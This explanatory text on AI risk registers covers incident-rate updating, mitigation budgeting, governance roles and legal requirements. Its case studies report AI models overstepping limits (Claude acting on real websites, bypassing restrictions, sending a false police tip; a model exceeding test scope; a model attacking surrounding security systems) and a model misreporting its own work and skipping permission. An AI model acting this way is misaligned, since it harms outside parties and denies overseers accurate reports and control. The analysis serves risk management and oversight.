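A developer can also take a middle course with a doubtful entry, keeping it open with a lower priority and a simple test. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 with its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help. It decided that a model reaching the original threshold would not need stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing.

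### Updating R3 after four incidents

Suppose the invented developer reviews R3 six months after writing the entry. In that time, its agents have strayed onto other people's systems four times. All four incidents were nuisances, such as forms filled with nonsense, so the developer leaves the estimated loss at $8 million.

Four incidents in half a year suggest eight a year, but such a short record could be bad luck. The developer can combine it with the earlier estimate by using a *Gamma distribution*, which describes uncertainty about how often something happens. It has two parameters. The *shape* acts like a number of incidents already seen, and the *rate* acts like the number of years spent watching for them. The developer's original estimate has a shape of 3.32 and a rate of 1 year, as if it had watched for one year and seen 3.32 incidents. If incidents occur independently of one another,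 the chance of at least one in the coming year is

1 − (rate ÷ (rate + 1))^shape = 1 − (1/2)^3.32 = 90%

which is the figure in the register. To update the estimate, the developer adds the new incidents to the shape and the new observation time to the rate. The expected number of incidents per year is the shape divided by the rate.

| | Original estimate | After four incidents in half a year |
|---|---|---|
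| Shape | 3.32 | 7.32 |
| Rate | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Expected incidents per year | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Chance of at least one in the coming year | 90% | 98% |
| Likelihood band | 5 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 10 | 10 |

The expected number of incidents has risen by almost half, but the matrix shows no change because band 5 covers all probabilities above 60%. The band would be the same if the agents strayed every day. For frequent events, the register should record the expected number per year as well as the probability of at least one.

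The matrix could also exaggerate the change. If the four incidents had been a typical mix of cheap and expensive ones, the estimated loss would have risen from $8 million to about $10.8 million. That is just inside the next consequence band, so the score would have jumped from 10 to 15.

The new estimate depends on how much the developer trusts the old one. If the original figure was little more than a guess, the developer could treat it as three months of evidence instead of a year, and the expected number would be 6.4. Four incidents also don't prove that the agents have become less reliable, because under the original estimate the chance of at least four in half a year was already 12%. The calculation also assumes that the agents do the same amount of work throughout. A developer whose agents are taking on more work each month should count incidents per million tasks instead.

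Slow detection makes the estimate too low. If the developer takes two months to notice each incident, it has not yet seen any incidents that occurred in the last two months. The four incidents then come from four months of observation, and the expected number of incidents is 5.5 a year (7.32 ÷ 1.33).

### Unintended actions on real websites

A two-month delay of this kind occurred at Anthropic in 2026. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents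 it had reported earlier.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In the invented register, these incidents would belong in R3, and Anthropic had reasons to update such an entry well before October. It reported three of the cybersecurity incidents on 30 July. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so these cases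 are weak evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong, but they were still a good reason to raise the likelihood in an entry like R3 and to search for milder cases elsewhere.

The source field should have changed in August too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network settings can fix a misconfigured test, but they do less about a model that behaves the same way on an ordinary website it has permission to use.

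The false tip required two further changes to the register, with different dates. Once staff discovered it, they could add it to the count for July, when it happened. They should also have revised the field for current mitigations on the day they discovered it, because monitoring that takes two months to detect a problem can't stop an agent in time. The typical time between an incident and its detection would make a good KCI. The tip's small impact is a reason to leave the consequence rating unchanged, but the risk owner can't use it to judge whether the monitoring works.

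These are the dates of public reports, and Anthropic may have updated its internal records sooner. It has also changed its mitigations, for example by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A register entry would need another update after such a change, since the old rate of incidents may no longer apply.

### An estimate just below a threshold

Anthropic's August risk report raises a different problem, because the company already had the relevant information. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (14 August 2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. Anthropic thought that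 estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous report,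 from February, METR had concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

The invented register lacks an entry for automated AI research, which is the entry that should have changed. By 14 August at the latest, that entry's KRI should have read "about 2, possibly higher", with a note that the threshold might already have been crossed. Anthropic moved towards that position in November. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it first stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

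Anthropic could reasonably reply that nobody could have proved in August that it had crossed the threshold. Even in October, according to Brinsa, METR's team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and different assumptions about the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of indicator also matters. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this is poor evidence of how fast the models improve, because a quicker experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

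But a developer can update an entry without proof that a threshold has been crossed. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the developer can record a possible crossing, measure again within weeks and start preparing the stronger safeguards. It could also set an earlier trigger, for example at 1.5, to allow for measurement error.

Outside reviewers can correct an entry, but they take time. METR's review appeared twelve weeks after the August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. At that pace, twelve weeks bring as much progress as twenty-four weeks did before.

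## From a ranked list to a choice of mitigations

A developer with an accurate, current ranking of its risks still has to decide which mitigations to pay for. The best choices are those that remove the most risk per dollar, provided that no risk stays above the developer's tolerance. These do not always target the largest risk, because the measures available against it may be expensive or may barely work.

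### Spending $10 million

Suppose the developer in the invented register has $10 million to spend over one year and four mitigations to choose from. These figures are also invented.

| Mitigation | Cost | Effect | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, better filters on requests and answers | $4 million | Halves the chance of R1, from 10% to 5% | $25 million | $6.25 |
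| M2, moving the weights to servers that few staff can reach | $6 million | Cuts the chance of R2 from 2% to 0.5% | $30 million | $5.00 |
| M3, extra training on medical questions | $5 million | Cuts the expected loss from R4 by a third | $14 million | $2.80 |
| M4, tighter permissions for agents | $1 million | Halves the expected loss from R3 | $3.6 million | $3.60 |

If managers fund the risks in order of their matrix scores, they first buy M3 for the medical advice (R4), then M1 for the cyberattack (R1). The remaining $1 million isn't enough for M2, so they buy M4. The three mitigations avoid $42.6 million of expected loss, but the chance that somebody steals the weights (R2) stays at 2%, twice the developer's 1% limit for losses above $1 billion.

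M1 and M2 together also cost $10 million. They avoid $55 million and reduce the chance of a theft to 0.5%. Across the whole register, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year falls from about 2.5% to about 0.75%.

The managers' mistake was to rank the risks instead of comparing the mitigations, and better figures for the risks would not have prevented it. The order by expected loss is R1, R4, R2, R3. Managers who followed it would buy M1 and M3, find that they couldn't afford M2, and end up with the same three mitigations as before.

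Buying in order of loss avoided per dollar works here, but it can fail when a mitigation doesn't fit into the remaining budget. With $9 million, the developer would buy M1, skip M2, buy M4 and have $4 million left over. That plan avoids $28.6 million of loss a year, while M1 and M3 would use the full $9 million and avoid $39 million. However, only M2 brings the theft within tolerance, and the best affordable plan that includes it is M2 and M4, which avoids $33.6 million. Staying within tolerance at this budget therefore means avoiding $5.4 million less loss a year in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster. With four candidates, somebody can check all 16 combinations by hand, and software can check a longer list.

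The choice at $10 million is also not very sensitive to bad estimates. Both plans include M1, so uncertainty about cyberattacks doesn't affect the comparison. The plans differ only in that one adds M2, worth $30 million, and the other adds M3 and M4, worth $17.6 million together. If M2 prevents three quarters of thefts, it is the better choice whenever the current chance of a theft is above about 1.2% a year. The experts' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 6%, so the developer can choose M2 without resolving their disagreement.

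### What the example leaves out

The table matches each mitigation with a single risk, but M2 would also reduce R1. Thieves can remove the model's safeguards, which raises the chance of a major cyberattack from 10% to 40% a year. M2 makes a theft 1.5 percentage points less likely, so it avoids a further $2.25 million a year in expected losses (1.5% × 30% × $500 million), unless the $2 billion estimate for R2 already includes such attacks. Somebody who can see the whole register has to add up these savings and check that no loss is counted twice.

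Savings from two mitigations for the same risk don't simply add up. Suppose the developer buys M1 and then a second filter that stops half of the gangs that get past the first. If the two filters fail independently, the second avoids $12.5 million, half as much as M1, because M1 has already removed half of the risk. If both filters rely on the same underlying model, a technique that gets past one may also get past the other, and the second filter could avoid almost nothing.

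In a report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers typically use several layers of protection and test them one at a time and in combination. Testing a single layer makes it easier to locate a weakness, while testing them together can uncover problems between layers that each work properly alone. A register should use the combined result, since an attacker faces all the layers together. If the model is stolen, they can all fail at once, since training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse, according to the Forum.

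Mitigations also take time to build. If M2 takes nine months, it avoids only $7.5 million in its first year. Assuming everything else works immediately, M1 and M2 would together avoid $32.5 million that year, against $42.6 million for the plan based on matrix scores. Over three years M1 and M2 would avoid more, $142.5 million against $127.8 million, but a manager with an annual target might still pick the wrong plan. The developer would also exceed its risk tolerance during the nine months, so it would need a temporary measure, such as keeping the weights offline except when staff are using them.

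According to the Forum, some companies plan their mitigations around forecasts of risk for this reason. If a forecast is wrong, the remaining option is to stop and wait. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the mitigations are ready. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of its workloads involving Astra or cyber models paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. These environments were scarce, so the order of the moves was also a choice of mitigations, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first.

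A mitigation can also create new risks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Suppose M1 hinders defenders enough that a gang's attack succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of a major attack becomes 80% × 12.5% × 55% = 5.5%, and M1 avoids $22.5 million instead of $25 million. M1 is still worth buying, but its cost should also include the value of the time customers lose to false alarms, even though the developer doesn't pay for that time.

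### Finding candidates in the MIT repository

The best mitigation may not be among the four the developer considered. To find others, the developer could search a companion to the MIT database of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* presents this free database of 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks, about half of which date from 2025. The researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts to suggest further documents.

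The database sorts each mitigation by its domain (what it is supposed to achieve) and its instrument (how it brings about the change). It also records who would carry out the mitigation, when in an AI system's life they would do so, which risk it addresses, and which step of risk management it supports. The researchers used a language model to help assign these labels and checked the results against human reviewers.

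A developer could link the database to its register by labelling the register's entries with the database's risk categories. For R2, staff would filter the database for security risks, then for measures a developer can take itself, then for those that apply before release. They would still have to work out what each promising idea would cost, how long it would take, how much it would reduce the risk and which KCI would show whether it worked. The initiative also proposes PRIMER, a reporting standard for describing mitigations consistently, which could help staff compare ideas from different sources.

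It makes sense to keep the chosen mitigations in a separate table and give each one its own identifier. Mitigation M2 could then appear under both risks R1 and R2, with its cost listed only once. If someone later proposed cancelling M2 to save money, the owners of both risks would learn of it.

The database lists mitigations that people have proposed, but as the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges, it does not show which ones organisations use or how well they work. A measure may therefore appear in many frameworks simply because it is familiar. The database also excludes documents about a single risk or a single type of AI system, so it may lack specialist guides to protecting model weights. The owner of R2 should look for those separately.

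### Rules for deciding how much is enough

Comparing mitigations by cost helps a developer spend a given budget, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be or when a risk is low enough. Four rules for deciding this are in use or under discussion, and they would lead the invented developer to buy different mitigations.

| Rule | What the developer buys | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance | M2, for $6 million | Only R2 is above a limit |
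| As low as reasonably practicable | All four, for $16 million, and perhaps more | None costs far more than it is worth |
| Cost-benefit analysis | All four, for $16 million | Each avoids more than it costs |
| Marginal risk | M3 and M4; M1 and M2 only if rivals are careful | Criminals may be able to use a rival's model instead |

SaferAI favours a fixed risk tolerance, and OpenAI uses a version of one but doesn't publish a probability for it. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI deploys a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels only after adding mitigations that reduce the risk enough. It also applies safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A fixed limit prevents managers from accepting more risk for the sake of a profitable launch, but it gives them no reason to reduce risk below the limit. R1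 is exactly at its 10% limit, so under this rule alone the developer would not buy M1, even though M1 avoids the most loss per dollar.

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test addresses that drawback by requiring a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from a 1949 British court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive still applies it. Suppose a second filter would prevent $12.5 million in losses but cost $15 million. A company weighing costs against benefits would reject the filter, but under ALARP it would probably have to buy it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company, which is appropriate when the risks fall on outsiders. But there is no agreed figure for "grossly", and safety regulators often judge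 what is practicable by looking at established good practice, which frontier AI has little of.

IEC 31010 lists ALARP at B.8.2, among techniques for evaluating how significant a risk is, and cost-benefit analysis at B.9.2, among techniques for selecting between options, so a developer can use the two together. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that it stops vivid dangers from drawing money away from larger ones. A developer can also use it to question its own budget. Stopping at $10 million means turning down M3 and M4, which would cost $6 million and avoid $17.6 million in losses.

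The result depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose only a tenth of each loss falls on the company. M1 then costs the company $4 million and saves it $2.5 million, M2 costs $6 million and saves $3 million, and M3 and M4 don't pay for themselves. A company that counted only its own losses would buy none of these mitigations. Cost-benefit analysis is also of little use when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of a thousand, because an analyst can then justify almost any amount of spending.

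Under the marginal-risk rule, a developer considers how much harm its model adds to what others already make possible. If criminals can use a rival's equally capable model without safeguards, better filters on the developer's own model will prevent few attacks, and stolen weights will be less useful to a thief. Money for filters and security might then do more good elsewhere. Besides the conditions described earlier, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information supporting its claim that they are. If every developer accepted that condition, they couldn't lower one another's standards. But a single careless company that hadn't accepted it could still leave the rest with a very low standard to exceed.

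The most defensible approach combines the first three rules. The developer first funds the mitigations needed to bring every risk within tolerance, and pauses if it can't afford them. It then funds other mitigations in order of loss avoided per dollar. For harms it could not undo, it spends somewhat beyond the point where costs equal benefits. Marginal risk helps predict how much good a mitigation will do, but it is a poor reason to exceed a tolerance, since the harm to victims is the same whether or not a rival would have caused it.

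OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards is narrower than this. For each threshold, the company identifies the ways the harm could occur, finds safeguards against each one, and decides how to measure the safeguards and how well they must perform. The resulting Safeguards Report contains much of what a good register entry would, including an assessment of residual risk. But the procedure covers one deployment at a time and has no step for comparing costs, so the company can't use it to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on reducing the risk from cyberattacks or from medical advice.

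### Whether recorded risks change decisions

The best public evidence that a written record can redirect a developer's effort comes from OpenAI's two Astra models of September 2026. OpenAI slowed development of the first, GPT-6 Astra, in August because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

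On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large paused training run after putting new safety requirements in place. On 1 September, it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, because the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The April 2025 framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether that complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI specified those safeguards.

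The delay led to measurable improvements. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also used the Hugging Face incident to design a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Incident records should inform mitigations in this way. Without the cost of each improvement, though, nobody outside the company can calculate which gave the best value.

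On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the second model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had got worse at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

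In a register's terms, a KRI had risen while a KCI had fallen. OpenAI's framework treats a model's honesty and obedience as possible safeguards against the harm it could do on its own, so a less honest model has weaker safeguards. Under the if-then rules in the SaferAI proposal, that combination would also be grounds for stopping. The setback came only weeks after OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, which is a reason to measure the KCIs again for every version rather than assume that earlier results still hold.

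The decision shows that test results can stop a release, and Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning one over safety. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when stopping is expensive. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new model to sell (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the release.

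The public accounts don't mention a risk register. A formal check was probably involved, because with GPT-6 Astra OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. But a developer can set a pass mark without estimating likelihood or loss. The accounts also don't cover whether OpenAI considered a cheaper option, such as releasing the model with fewer permissions, or how it weighed the lost revenue.

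A detailed written record does not always lead a company to stop, either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with the position of Anthropic, which had just published a 186-page risk report and held that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies may have been right about their own models. To show that a register influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have to produce an entry dated before 28 September that set out the limit for the tests, the alternatives and their costs.

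## Who keeps the register, who may read it, and what the law requires

A dated entry is good evidence of why a company made a decision only if the decision-makers could not rewrite the entry later. Risk management therefore divides the work on a register among people with different interests. Laws and standards now require some of the same records, mostly under other names. People still disagree about how much of a register outsiders should see.

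### Owners, challengers, auditors and the board

Campos and colleagues recommend a division of roles that comes from other industries. *Risk owners* make the decisions. In the invented register, Piet Janssen decides how to reduce the risk of a cyberattack (R1) and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Janssen also heads deployment, and suspending a model would hurt that department's results. A risk owner needs this kind of authority, but it also gives the owner a reason to rate their own risks too low.

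A *central risk function*, led by a chief risk officer who owns no risks, runs the process and challenges the risk owners, so it is the natural keeper of the register. Its staff would ask Janssen why R1 is marked "tolerable" when 39% of the simulated results exceed the limit. They can't overrule Janssen, but they can record their objection in the entry and take it to a committee of senior managers. They also prepare the board's risk information, so they can make sure the confidence field stays in the summary.

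*Internal audit* checks whether the process works as described. Internal auditors are company employees, but they report to the board's audit committee, so the managers they inspect don't control them. An auditor might ask for the records of the 16 test teams in R1, confirm that the teams attacked the current release, and check whether six engineers are really working on the filters. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". They suggest outside auditors where the company's own auditors lack technical expertise.

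The *board* oversees the senior managers, who may make short-term decisions under pressure from deadlines and quarterly results. ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk (European edition published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, 2024), assigns the governing body to set the overall appetite for risk and leaves managers to identify, assess and treat individual risks. The invented developer's board would need to know that the risk of weight theft (R2) is above the company's limit. It should ask who accepted the excess risk and when it will be back within the limit.

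Formal roles are of little use if staff keep bad news to themselves. Campos and colleagues also want staff to have a way to report problems anonymously and a culture in which nobody suffers for doing so. Such reporting is one of the few ways to reveal the taboo risks that managers leave out of registers.

Developers' published safety frameworks seldom describe these roles. Besides the weak scores for risk ownership, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies may have auditors they don't mention. If they don't have them, this gap should be easier to close than most, because other industries already know how to set up internal audit and doing so requires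 no scientific advance.

A developer with 20 employees can't staff four separate functions. It could still have someone other than the risk's owner approve each change to a rating, and ask one director to read the register every quarter.

### What the law and the standards require

Five texts matter most to AI developers in late 2026: Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and the standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. Several require or recommend a record equivalent to a risk register, though none requires a register by name.

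| Text | Force | Record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, but not yet applicable | Equivalent to a register, for each high-risk system |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Equivalent to a register of severe risks, for each of the most advanced models |
| SB 53 | Law | Neither a register nor an equivalent, but a published framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Equivalent to a register |
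| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Recommends records, requires none |

*Article 9* covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's official text, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to have a risk management system that is "established, implemented, documented and maintained". The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, allow for foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what it learns once the system is in use. It must also judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider could hardly show this without a list of hazards that gives a rating and a reason for each, which amounts to a register.

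Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. SaferAI similarly advises setting thresholds before the results are in. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A full register would also track risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems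 meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Once the rules apply, regulators will be able to read much of the record. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers must keep their technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after a system goes on the market. An authority can demand whatever it needs to check compliance if it gives its reasons, but it must keep what it receives confidential. Providers must also set out in writing what managers and other staff are responsible for, though the Act doesn't require a named owner for each risk.

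**The Code of Practice** matters more to frontier developers. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies can sign the Code or show compliance with the Act another way. The underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

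According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories to the Code follow a structured process to compile a list of systemic risks. The list always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk on the list, the company develops scenarios of how harm could occur. It must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, to search for risks the list omits. The companies' own frameworks scored worst on this search.

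The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to update the report when it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

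The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time.

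SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their staff use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

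SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If somebody stole the invented developer's weights (R2) and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to report the theft under the Code but might not have to report it in California. One document can still serve both regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code, and has headings for model reports, their updates and the allocation of responsibility for risks.

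**The two ISO/IEC standards** are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The organisation has to assess its AI risks at planned intervals, keep the results and have a plan for treating the risks. Most organisations would use a register for this. A certificate is evidence that the process exists, but a company could hold one and still have risks that outsiders would find unacceptable.

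ISO/IEC 23894 only gives advice and doesn't require anyone to keep a risk register, though it adopts the vocabulary of ISO Guide 73, including the definition of one. It recommends a documented inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, which is sensible to have before listing the risks. It also recommends naming people with the authority to address AI risks and people responsible for the process, much like the split between owners and the central risk function.

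A developer could keep one register for all these texts, mark which rules apply to each entry, and extract what each authority needs. Keeping a separate record for each text would be wasteful, because they divide the same company's risks in different ways. In the invented register, the cyberattack (R1) would belong in a report under the Code as cyber offence, and the stray agents (R3) as possible loss of control. The theft (R2) would matter for the Code's security rules.

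Harmful medical advice (R4) might not appear in any legally required record. A general-purpose model doesn't become a high-risk system just because people ask it about their health, although a version sold to hospitals for diagnosis would probably be one. A developer that recorded only what the law requires could therefore miss R4, which has the second largest expected loss in the register.

### The dispute over access

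One reason to let outsiders read a register is that they could check whether the company acts on the risks it lists. Campos and colleagues argue that without transparency, neither the public nor regulators can judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. They also want disclosures to cover risks to society, whereas publicly traded companies normally describe risks to themselves. If the invented developer published its register, anyone could see that R2 exceeds the limit and ask a year later whether it still does.

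The same entries would help people who wish the company harm. A thief would learn from R2 that many staff can reach the servers, and might try to bribe one. Criminals would learn from R1 that a quarter of the test teams got past the safeguards within a week. The victim of an attack could quote "tolerable, with no margin" in court as proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. Keeping the register private gives only partial protection against lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

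Some of these concerns apply inside the company too, since the thief could be an employee. SaferAI wants every employee to be able to look up the status of each risk. The developer could let all staff see each risk's description, owner, rating and deadlines, but restrict the details of how somebody might get past a safeguard.

Critics of publication also fear that owners will write bland entries if they expect outsiders to read them. The best evidence comes from companies' annual reports. Jaworski and Sutton (*The AI Risk Observatory*, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports did so substantively, meaning they described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

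Most of the rest were vague. About 79% of all the 2025 reports that mentioned AI as a risk named an area of concern, such as compliance with AI rules, without explaining how harm might occur or what the company was doing about it. Only about 11% were pure boilerplate. The researchers read the passages that the language model had marked as harm and found real incidents caused by AI in just four reports.

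The 4.3% figure depends on how the researchers classified whole reports. They gave each report the most common rating among its passages on AI risk, so a report with one precise paragraph and several vague ones did not count as substantive. The language model found 97% of the passages about risk in a test set that a person had labelled. The line between moderate and substantive is more subjective, and Jaworski and Sutton treat that rating as approximate.

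The pattern is similar in the United States, where a false or incomplete filing can lead to a lawsuit or even criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but that many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details of mitigations. Legal liability has evidently not been enough to make companies specific. It may even discourage them, since Jaworski and Sutton suggest that a company might rationally be vague to avoid lawsuits or a bad reaction from investors.

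These studies support the prediction that published lists of risks will be bland, but they are weak evidence about internal registers. Most of the companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, and companies write annual reports for shareholders. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that a company may have the details internally but leave them out of its report. Nobody compared a company's internal register with its published account, so the studies can't show whether publication made the writing vague or the company had nothing more precise to publish.

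Rules seem to affect how much companies disclose. AI was mentioned as a risk in 6.4% of the 2025 reports from companies on AIM, a London market for smaller companies with lighter governance rules, compared with 57.8% on the Main Market. Differences in company size could explain part of the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that companies also wrote more about cybersecurity after US regulators issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved.

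### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun trying a middle course, in which outsiders work inside the company and publish their conclusions. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

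OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Four organisations bring a wider range of skills than one, but an agreed scope could leave out a risk that an evaluator would have asked about after reading the whole register.

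Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment of how fast AI research was speeding up at the company. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Still, METR publicly criticised the company's August risk report, and did so more precisely than it could have without seeing the private figures.

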